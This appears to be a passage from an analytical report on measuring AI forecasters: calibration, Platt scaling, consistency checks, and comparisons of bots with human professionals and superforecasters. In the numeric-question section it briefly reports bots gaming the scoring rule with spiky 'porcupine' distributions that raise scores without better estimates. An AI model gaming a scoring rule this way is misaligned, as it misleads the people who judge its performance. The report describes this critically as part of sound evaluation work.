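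Part of the disagreement may be luck, because live results arrive slowly and the samples are small. Chai and colleagues had 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket. FutureSearch reports that even with about 1,900 questions it could not separate Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude Fable 5, whose scores differed by 0.0005. On 1,810 questions, its estimate of its own system's lead over the best single-model agent had a margin of error of about 0.003. If scores vary about as much on the Polymarket set, the margin of error there is about 0.011, nearly twice DeepForecaster-PPO's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All ten agents that Chai and colleagues ran on the Polymarket questions scored worse than the human reference, which had a Brier score of 0.134 and was apparently the market price.

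## Tests of calibration, consistency and reasoning

A Brier score does not show how a model reached its forecasts. Two models that both score 0.15 can have different faults. One may be good at judging which events are more likely, but overstate its confidence. The other may give each of two rivals in the same election a 60% chance of winning when asked about them in separate chats, or get a forecast right for reasons that had nothing to do with the outcome. Researchers have separate tests for these faults, and can run some of them before the outcomes are known.

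### Reliability diagrams

Researchers draw a reliability diagram by sorting forecasts into ranges and plotting the average forecast in each range against the share of the forecasted events that happened. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. If events given a 90% chance happen less than 90% of the time, and events given a 10% chance happen more than 10% of the time, the forecasts are too extreme.

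*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that resolved in October and November 2025. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, with Nel's ten ranges merged into five. The last column applies a correction explained below.

| Forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Events that happened | Average after correction |
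|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% | 21% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% | 33% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% | 43% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% | 53% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% | 69% |

Claude was clearly overconfident at both ends of the probability scale, though the individual points are noisy. Of the 20 events it rated above 90%, 14 happened, which is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 88%.

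Nel claims that extra reasoning makes calibration worse. GPT-5.2, running with extended reasoning, had an average gap of 39.5 percentage points between forecasts and outcomes, compared with 12 for Claude, but most of GPT-5.2's gap seems to come from a misunderstanding of the prompt. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer is yes. GPT-5.2 answered no to 231 questions, yet gave a probability below 50% only once. It was evidently giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident and correct no was scored as a very bad forecast.

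If GPT-5.2's figures represent confidence in its own answers, its average confidence was 80% and it was right 65% of the time, so it was still overconfident, but by 15 points rather than 40. On the same measure, Claude's average confidence was 74% and it was right 69% of the time. The other three models also seem to have misread the instruction on some questions, so Nel's finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate is unreliable too.

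A newer study, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found instead that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration. Its questions are not forecasts, but the results show that the most accurate model is not always the best calibrated.

### Platt scaling

Overconfidence this regular is easy to correct with Platt scaling. The AIA Forecaster's developers used a single constant, but the full version adds a second, which shifts all the forecasts toward Yes or No:

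log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = a + b × log[p / (1 − p)].

Researchers choose a and b to fit forecasts whose outcomes they know. For Claude's 300 forecasts, the best fit is roughly a = −0.28 and b = 0.48. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. Multiplying by 0.48 and subtracting 0.28 gives 0.77, which converts back to a probability of 68%.

This correction would improve Claude's Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.215. That improvement is slightly overstated because the constants come from the same questions, but it is similar to what Metaculus found when it applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The bots' Brier scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

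A gain of 0.016 is slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 on FutureSearch's questions. If simple arithmetic with two numbers can produce that gain, it seems odd to call the original fault poor judgment. The model had already extracted the useful information from the evidence and only attached the wrong probabilities to it.

As long as b is positive, Platt scaling doesn't change which of two events a model rates as more likely. It therefore can't correct a model that gives a doomed bill a higher probability than one that is sure to pass. On FutureSearch's questions, removing all calibration error would reduce Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 from 0.015 to 0.010, so most of that lead came from better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

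*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model whose estimates were extremely badly calibrated but still ranked problems usefully. The model estimated its chances of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics, then tried to solve them. Its estimates averaged 62%, about six times its actual success rate of 10% (nine problems). Its Brier score was 0.351, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. But when a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The model solved two of the 42 problems it rated at 50–59%, and three of the eight it rated at 80–89%. Someone could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to give it first, but not as literal probabilities of success.

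But a correction does not always work on new questions. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried Platt scaling on a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, it made the Brier score 1.7% worse. A single formula also can't correct a model that overestimates the chance of war and underestimates the chance of an election upset, because it treats every 30% forecast alike. Knowing when to be confident is therefore still partly a matter of judgment, and someone who asks a chatbot a single question gets an uncorrected forecast anyway.

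### A sure profit from two forecasts

Calibration can be measured only once outcomes are known. Consistency checks avoid the wait by comparing a model's forecasts with each other. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one forecast must be wrong, whoever wins.

The usual way to measure such a contradiction is to treat the forecasts as prices. Suppose the model will buy or sell contracts that pay a dollar if a given party wins, at prices equal to its probabilities. A trader sells the model one contract on each of the two parties for 60 cents apiece and collects $1.20. At most one party can win, so the trader pays out at most a dollar and keeps at least 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book, and making the profit is called arbitrage. Two forecasts of 40% would not guarantee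 a profit, because a trader who bought both contracts for 80 cents would lose that money if a third candidate won.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into an automated test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their measure assumes a market in which a trader who moves the price of the actual outcome from p to q earns log(q/p). In the election example, the trader moves both parties' prices from 60% to 50%. This earns log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182 on the winning party. It earns log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the losing party, because the price of "does not win" rises from 40% to 50%. The total profit is 0.041 whichever of the two parties wins.

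This profit is also an improvement in the logarithmic score. Replacing both forecasts with 50% would reduce the model's total penalty by at least 0.041, whichever party wins. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, where small differences in probability matter more. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite allow a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% allow 0.057, although both totals are ten points away from 100%.

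### Generating the related questions

Paleka and colleagues started with 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. Since most questions based on an article would resolve Yes, they had the model swap in other people, places or organizations to produce more No answers. GPT-4o then wrote logically related questions, such as the opposite of a question or a combination of two. For combinations, they scored how relevant the two questions were to each other, to avoid pairing unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call rejected groups that lacked the intended logical relationship.

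Each forecaster answered the questions separately, without seeing its other answers. The answers were then checked for consistency in ten ways. The table lists five of these checks and, for each, the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
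|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check stands out, perhaps because passing it requires some understanding of how two events affect each other. But the platform figures come from only 14 forecasters, and several were the same model with a different prompt. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true value from 0.13 to 0.87. Paleka and colleagues also compared Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between consistency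 and accuracy may therefore exist simply because better models do better at both.

### Consistent but wrong

Inconsistent forecasts prove that something is wrong, but passing a consistency check shows very little about whether forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly, as does one who is certain of a single, detailed and completely mistaken story about the future.

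Forcing forecasts to be consistent with one another doesn't necessarily make them better. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the arbitrage profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate.

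Making two forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts conflict, and setting both to 45% removes the conflict. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and the adjustment makes it less accurate.

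GPT-5.1's forecasts for a question and its negation typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 points. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasons behind a group of related forecasts before revising them. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions. The revision removed most of the contradictions and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasons, the improvement was only 2.7%, about the same as from adjusting the numbers mechanically. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%.

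The small model was also trained on real outcomes, so some of its gain may come from correcting GPT-5.1's recurring errors rather than resolving contradictions. Still, the drop from 9.3% to 2.7% suggests that the reasons contained useful information that the original forecasts did not fully reflect.

The same experiment shows that improving calibration can make forecasts less consistent. Platt scaling increased contradictions among sets of mutually exclusive outcomes by 28%. For example, if three outcomes each have a one-in-three chance, their probabilities add up to 100%, but scaling them with b = √3 and a = 0 lowers each to 23%, for a total of 69%.

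### Newer models still contradict themselves

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 mostly newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on next-day stock returns. They calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked against a model's forecasts. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall in one range, 38% for the neighbouring range, and 82% for the two combined.

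The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar. It separated the models in 101 of the 105 pairs, while Brier scores did so in only 32. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, much higher than most of the correlations in the earlier study.

Stock returns are a favourable case for using consistency as an easy and precise substitute for accuracy. A forecaster could copy the frequencies of the past 60 days, which were in the prompt, and get perfect consistency and decent accuracy. A question about a Nigerian strike has no such frequencies to copy. The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an older open model from August 2025, and few people would choose it over Claude Fable 5 for a difficult forecast because it was more consistent.

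Consistency also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B's answers to questions about a stock became less consistent when Andrews and Sarkar added a real headline about the company, and even when they added that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Its contradictions almost disappeared when they gave it all 14 questions about a stock together.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same effect with ForecastBench questions. For almost every rule, their three models broke it in more than half the scenarios when they saw the related questions in separate chats. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the related questions in one chat, its violation rate fell to 10%. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that most models on Prophet Arena already handled exclusive and nested markets reliably. A serious test has to ask the two election questions separately, because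 a model that sees both can make its probabilities consistent without forecasting the election any better.

### Checking the evidence behind a forecast

A model can pass every consistency check and still forecast for bad reasons. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) try to measure the reasons directly in *WORLDREASONER*. Their benchmark is a backtest with 345 questions, 248 written from news articles and 97 taken from Polymarket. In some versions, the agent also draws a graph of the events it predicts will lead to the outcome.

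After the question resolves, another agent reads later reports and builds a graph of what actually happened. The benchmark then gives three separate scores:

- Outcome quality measures whether the forecast was right, using accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score.
- Evidence quality is the share of the agent's sources that also appear in the evidence collected afterwards.
- Reasoning quality is the share of the five most important events that the agent's graph contains, with dates no more than a week off.

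Chi and colleagues tested six models on a subset of 120 questions, excluding for each model those that opened before its training cutoff. This left 55 questions for GPT-5.4. Without search, it was right 69% of the time on all 120 questions but only 53% on those 55. Some of the difference may be luck, but it suggests that the model got many of its correct answers from memory.

Search raised the models' average accuracy from 59% to 69%, but accuracy fell to 64% when they also had to draw a graph. With both search and graphs, 63% of the sources behind correct forecasts were relevant, compared with 48% for incorrect ones. With search alone, the figures were 64% and 62%. The relevance of the sources was therefore only loosely connected with whether a forecast was correct.

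The reasoning score is harder to trust. On average, the graphs contained 10% of the important events, partly because many of those events had not happened by the simulated date. Hindsight also favours reasons that fit the outcome. If a forecaster has excellent reasons for giving an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, later reports will mostly explain why it didn't.

The reference graphs also contain many errors. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, including 26 events that appeared to be fabricated. They did not check every causal link. The evidence score is more reliable, but it can penalize an agent for citing a different newspaper's report of the same event.

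### Does more reasoning help?

One can test a model's reasoning by letting it think longer and seeing whether its forecasts improve, instead of judging what it writes. Metaculus did this with eight pairs of bots in its spring 2026 bot tournament. The two bots in each pair used the same model and prompt, but one ran at a higher reasoning setting.

The bot with more reasoning won in all eight pairs. The largest reported gap was for GPT-5.1, which averaged 11.3 points at the high setting and 4.6 at the standard one. The score compares a bot with its rivals on a logarithmic scale, so on a yes-or-no question a lead of 6.7 points is like multiplying the probability given to the actual outcome by about 1.07. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.7 points and GPT-5.2 gained 2.2.

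If each pair were a fair coin flip, the probability of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256. But as Metaculus points out, the pairs are not fully independent because they answered the same questions. Two-thirds of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved No, so if longer reasoning makes every model assign lower probabilities to Yes, all eight could have gained for that reason alone. Resampling the questions and recalculating the average gain across the pairs would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

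The Metaculus comparison is still better evidence about reasoning than Nel's result for GPT-5.2, because it changed only the reasoning setting and covered eight models. It suggests that models forecast these questions better when they reason more, but it doesn't show whether the extra reasoning improved their calibration or their ability to distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

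### Running the tests on machine-written questions

Once a benchmark has outcomes, measuring calibration requires no more data, and machine-written question sets are large enough to measure it well. If 1,499 questions were divided evenly among ten probability ranges, the margin of error in each range would be at most about eight percentage points. A benchmark could publish each model's raw score beside a score corrected with constants estimated from earlier questions. The difference would show how much of a model's shortfall a user could correct.

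Consistency checks suit machine-written questions even better, because the related questions need no resolver. These questions also seem to be of high quality. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, an AI judge approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations, and a manual review of 150 approved groups of all types found no errors. Adding a negation to each question doubles the number of forecasts, which is expensive for agents that search the web, but negating a random sample of questions would be enough. The checks are most valuable for long-range questions. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and anyone can run them now. Developers shouldn't train a model to pass the checks without also tracking its accuracy.

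Comparing reasoning settings is just as easy to automate, and would show whether more reasoning improves scores on a new question set. Checking a model's reasons still requires people. Software can build thousands of reference graphs, but when nearly a quarter of the events in them are wrong, a low score may result from errors in the graph. For now, an expert review of a sample of forecasts is probably more informative. Liptay and colleagues commissioned one for 130 of an agent's worst forecasts.

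## AI bots and professional forecasters on the same questions

A model can be well calibrated and consistent and still forecast worse than a skilled person. The cleanest way to compare them is to give people and models the same questions before the outcomes exist and hide each side's answers from the other. Metaculus has published six such contests since 2024 as part of its bot tournament series, now called FutureEval. In the recent ones, a team of ten Pro forecasters competed against a team of the ten best bots.

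### How a season works

In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions about events from January to May. One question was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March, and another was what the average US gasoline price would be in April (it was $4.103 a gallon). According to Metaculus, a new question opened every two hours and stayed open for 90 minutes. The ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each one, and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days.

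The Pros worked in a private tournament, so no bot could copy them, but they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. They also had AI tools to speed up their research, although those Metaculus asked in 2025 said learning to work as a team had helped more. The bots are therefore competing against skilled people with AI assistance, who are harder to beat than people working alone.

On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. On a numeric question, it is the average of their probability distributions.

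Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros do not answer. This matters because the best scores among 173 bots are partly luck. If all the bots were equally good and their errors were independent, the top ten on any set of questions would still average about two standard errors above the rest. The leading bots' standard errors on the questions they shared with the Pros were typically about four points, so picking the team on those questions could have added about eight points of luck to its members' average scores. In spring, a bot from Cassi AI had the fourth-highest bot total on the shared questions but was not on the team because it had missed the top ten on the others.

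### The head-to-head score

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) ≈ −22. If it does not, the bots gave No a 40% chance and the Pros gave it 25%, so the bots score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) ≈ +47.

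If the Pros' 75% is exactly right, the bots' expected score is 0.75 × (−22.3) + 0.25 × 47.0 ≈ −5. An average of −5 over a season would therefore be a large gap, the same as a team would get by forecasting 60% for every event with a 75% chance, against opponents who knew the true chance.

### Six contests

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
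| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer average and p-value, which together imply the interval in the table. For spring, Metaculus reports a one-sided p-value of 0.247, which is the chance of a Pro lead at least that large if the teams were equal. A two-sided p-value also counts bot leads of that size, so it is twice as high. Comparing the published 0.247 for spring with the published 0.935 for summer therefore makes the evidence seem to have changed more between the two seasons than it did.

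The Pros led in all six contests, and their lead was statistically significant in three of the first four. It was not significant in either 2026 season, but that doesn't show that the teams are equal. The spring interval includes a bot lead of two points, but it also reaches almost to −5, the score of the team that forecasts 60% when the true probability is 75%. The summer average is closer to zero, but its interval is wider, so it is weaker evidence of equality than the spring result. Pooling the two seasons, which assumes that the true gap was the same in both, gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1.

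To claim equality, Metaculus would have to decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. Neither season would pass with a margin of two points. Proving a small Pro lead would be just as hard. If the Pros are 1.25 points better and scores vary from question to question as much as they did in spring, a test would need about 1,650 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the lead. At about 100 questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would change in that time.

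The Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions. That count can be misleading because it ignores margins, and many of the bots' wins were larger. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the Pros say 95% while the bots say 85%. Both teams are off by five percentage points. The Pros will win by 11 points nine times out of ten and lose by 110 points the other time, so the bots come out about one point ahead on average. The spring results would fit a Pro team that made slightly more extreme forecasts than the bots and was usually right.

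The title of the spring report, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), makes two claims, and the evidence is much stronger for the one about the shrinking gap. The bots' average improved by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which is about four standard errors. Judging from the intervals, the standard deviation of single-question scores also fell from about 42 points to 18. The score is zero whenever the teams agree, so their forecasts had probably become much more similar. Part of the change may be due to the smaller share of multiple-choice questions in spring.

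### Why the bots caught up

The bots' scores got worse in the first half of 2025, although AI models were improving. One likely reason is that the first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions. Wilson and Bash report that the tournament added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, and the bots had trouble with them. The Pros had also had more practice as a team.

The competition among bots was getting tougher. Metaculus kept entering a simple GPT-4o bot with only minor changes to its prompt. It finished 4th of 55 in its first season, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. This decline is imperfect evidence that its rivals improved, because GPT-4o's knowledge was also going out of date.

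By spring 2026, bot builders had learned to get better forecasts from the models. Metaculus' own bots mostly do one search, run a fixed prompt five times and combine the answers. In the second quarter of 2025, three of the ten bots on the team were this simple, and the best simple bot came second of 96 in the tournament. In spring 2026, no simple bot made the team, and the best came 18th of 173. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that a good program around the model helps as much as about nine months of model progress. The estimate is based on fall 2025, when the five best bots beat comparable simple ones by 5 to 11 points per question and new models were adding about 0.9 points a month.

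Newer models probably helped too. Nine of the ten highest-placed builders who answered a survey about the spring tournament used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. Across all respondents, using GPT-5.4 correlated with a bot's results at 0.42, the highest of 33 features, but the correlation was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-6 Astra is newer than these models, so current bots could do better than the spring ones did.

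### Results by question type

| Question type | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 (55 questions) | −2.5 (63 questions) |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 (17 questions) | −5.0 (9 questions) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (21 questions) | +3.5 (21 questions) |

The bots improved on all three types of question, and in spring they beat the Pros on numeric questions. The numeric average seems to leave out six more questions whose answers were whole numbers. The multiple-choice result is nearly worthless because it is based on only nine questions. On yes-or-no questions, the Pros' lead of 2.5 points is about one standard error, if scores on those questions varied as much as scores in the whole set.

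The numeric result may not entirely reflect judgment. Forecasters answer these questions with a curve that shows how likely each value is, and they score well if the curve is high at the true value. Some bot builders noticed that certain quantities can only be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. Their bots submitted curves with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, which raised their scores without any better estimate of the answer. Metaculus calls this a "porcupine distribution" and changes the question's format when it finds one. But people still have to shape their curves on a screen, while a bot can submit a curve with exact values.

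Bots may also be better with numbers. Astral Codex Ten reports that a bot from the forecasting company Preseen beat every human in a Metaculus contest about finance, and guesses that the best bots are very slightly ahead in finance and very slightly behind in everything else. The spring results fit that guess, but 21 numeric questions are too few to add much support.

### Individuals and teams

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, nine did, and two bots beat the tenth. In summer, the Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, according to Wilson.

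In spring, individual Pros did much better than individual bots, even though the two teams were nearly level. One reason could be that each Pro sees the other nine Pros' forecasts before the question closes, so each Pro's answer already reflects much of what the team knows. The bots work separately, so combining their forecasts helps more. The best spring bot scored −4.5 by itself against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The team comparison is therefore fairer than the individual ranking.

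The ranking also depends on total points, which favors forecasters who answer everything. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average of 23.2 points per question was the fifth-highest among the top 20, but that could easily be luck, since the 95% interval runs from 11 to 35.

Adding more bots to the team stops helping quite early. In spring, performance began to fall at a team size of about ten and leveled off at around 50. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. As with the Gaza questions, correlated errors limit how much each added bot helps. If, for illustration, the bots were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten forecasts would reduce the variance of the error to 64% of a single bot's, and averaging 274 would reduce it only to 60%. In practice,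 each added bot is also weaker than the ones before it, so the median forecast eventually becomes that of a mediocre bot.

The team of all 274 bots did about as well against the Pros as the selected bots did in 2024, when they scored −11.3 and −8.9. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the typical bot has improved considerably.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also compete directly with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. On 20 August, partway through the summer Cup, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Metaculus users had earlier put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%.

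De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, and attributes much of their performance to diligence. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs. But he describes the Cup standings as "more like exhibition results" than a strict test.

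He is right to be cautious, because the order of the top five could be mostly luck. In the spring FutureEval contest, the head-to-head scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the score differences between two equally skilled Cup entrants vary as much, the difference between their totals after fifty questions has a standard deviation of about 128 points. In August, Laertes led the second-placed forecaster by 40 points and the fifth-placed one by 128. This calculation is only approximate because Cup scores cover the whole time a question is open, not one moment.

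Some skill carries over from one Cup to the next. Astral Codex Ten found that two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. In spring, 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions. If both top tens were random draws from a group of that size, about two names would appear in both, so four is only slightly more than expected by chance.

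The size of the field can also make a bot look better than it is. A simple Metaculus bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but most entrants answer too few questions to build up many points. Among the 54 who answered most of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle. Preseen's third place is much less affected by this, since it beat nearly all of these regular participants too.

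### Would machine-written questions give the same result?

People wrote the questions for these contests, and Metaculus says its own question writers wrote and hand-curated the ones in FutureEval. No comparable panel of professional forecasters seems to have answered FutureSearch's 1,499 machine-written questions, so nobody knows whether bots and Pros would be as close on those.

There are good reasons to expect something similar, since both sets cover a wide range of current events, most of the questions resolve within a few months, and about a third or slightly fewer of the yes-or-no questions resolve Yes. However, 44% of the spring FutureEval questions were numeric or multiple-choice, while FutureSearch's 1,499 are all yes-or-no, a type on which the Pros did a little better than they did overall. Bot builders have also spent several seasons tuning their bots on questions in Metaculus'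 style.

An AI resolver could also favor the bots, just as Gemini's answers might have favored Gemini's forecasts, and a small share of flawed questions could decide a contest this close. As an invented example, suppose the resolver and the bots interpret unclear rules the same way on 4% of machine-written questions. If the bots give the recorded answer a 60% chance on those questions and the Pros give it 30%, the bots gain 69 points on each. That adds 2.8 points to their average over the whole set, more than the gap in either 2026 season.

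Software writes the questions for MiniBench, Metaculus's series of two-week contests. Several prize winners in the fall 2025 main tournament said they used MiniBench for quick feedback, and in a survey, 54% of participants found it valuable for improving their bots. This is encouraging, but Metaculus could get stronger evidence from data it already has by comparing how the same bots rank in MiniBench and the main tournament.

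Such a comparison has to allow for luck. The reliability of a ranking is the correlation it would have with a repeat on new questions of the same kind. Even if two contests measure exactly the same skill, the expected correlation between their results is only

√(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

If a main tournament had a reliability of 0.8 and one MiniBench round had a reliability of 0.4, both invented figures, the expected correlation between them would be 0.57. A result of 0.5 would then be almost no evidence against MiniBench's questions. Combining the seven or so rounds that fit into a season would raise MiniBench's reliability to about 0.82 and the expected correlation to 0.81, so a low result would be much more informative.

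Comparing bots with each other cannot show how machine-written questions would affect the gap between bots and people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but half of those questions come from templates and are very different from the ones language models write. A better test would mix 100 machine-written questions with 100 of the usual ones in a FutureEval season, without telling the Pros or the bots which were which. If scores varied as much as they did in spring, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven points between the two kinds of question. It could easily miss a difference of two or three points, which would be enough to change which team wins.

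## AI systems and the 2024 superforecaster panel

Metaculus gives its Pro forecasters and the bots the same questions in the same season. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, had superforecasters answer ForecastBench questions once, in July 2024, and has measured every later AI system against those answers. In July 2026 it reported that the best systems had likely caught up with the superforecasters. It also promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December, so the claim of parity still depends on human forecasts more than two years old.

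### The panel

Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days. Working alone at first, each forecast 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer extra questions. Every question received at least three forecasts, with an average of eight, and the panel's official forecast was the median.

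Of the 200 questions, 110 were dataset questions, which asked for a probability on each of eight dates, and 90 were market questions, which asked for a single probability. An average share of 20 questions therefore included 11 dataset questions and nine market questions, and required 97 probabilities.

For comparison, 500 members of the public, recruited online, spent an hour on 20 questions each. These are the Brier scores on forecasts up to 180 days ahead:

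| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters clearly beat every model tested. Claude did better than the public on dataset questions but worse on market questions, even though it saw the market price. The overall score is the average of the two columns. The AIA Forecaster's developers reported a score of 0.111 for the same panel because they weighted all 498 forecasts equally, and 422 were on dataset questions.

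### How the gap closed

| Date and measure | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap | Same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, Brier score | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 | Yes |
| October 2025, adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 | No |
| January 2026, adjusted Brier score | 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.017 | No |
| September 2026, Brier Index | 68.9 | 68.8 | 0.1 points | No |

The September figures come from *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). A gap of 0.1 index points corresponds to less than 0.001 in Brier score. The panel's score changed even though its forecasts didn't, because the institute began adjusting for difficulty and more questions resolved. This makes small movements hard to interpret. Between October and January, for example, the gap shrank by 0.003 even though the best AI score didn't improve.

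The longer trend is more convincing. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They projected earlier parity on each question type alone, in June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. The overall date is probably later because different models led on each type, and overall parity requires one model that is good at both.

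In spring 2026, the superforecasters still had a comfortable lead on market questions. In April, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, published *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, which gives the panel's index as 80.3 and the best AI system's as 75.8, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.039 and 0.059. According to Dominus, a system from Cassi AI first passed the panel on these questions on 29 June.

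### What "parity" means here

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. It tested whether each system was as accurate as the panel overall and reported one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

The test behind Cassi's p-value of 0.41 is fairly noisy, and a high p-value can come from a noisy test, as in the FutureEval contests. The 0.41 is not the probability that the system and the panel are equally accurate. On market questions, Dominus found that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040) and the panel beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). The system's lead over the panel is therefore about 0.005, with a margin of error of about 0.024 because the two answered different questions. If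 superforecasters were really better by 0.017 on these questions, a comparison this noisy would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time.
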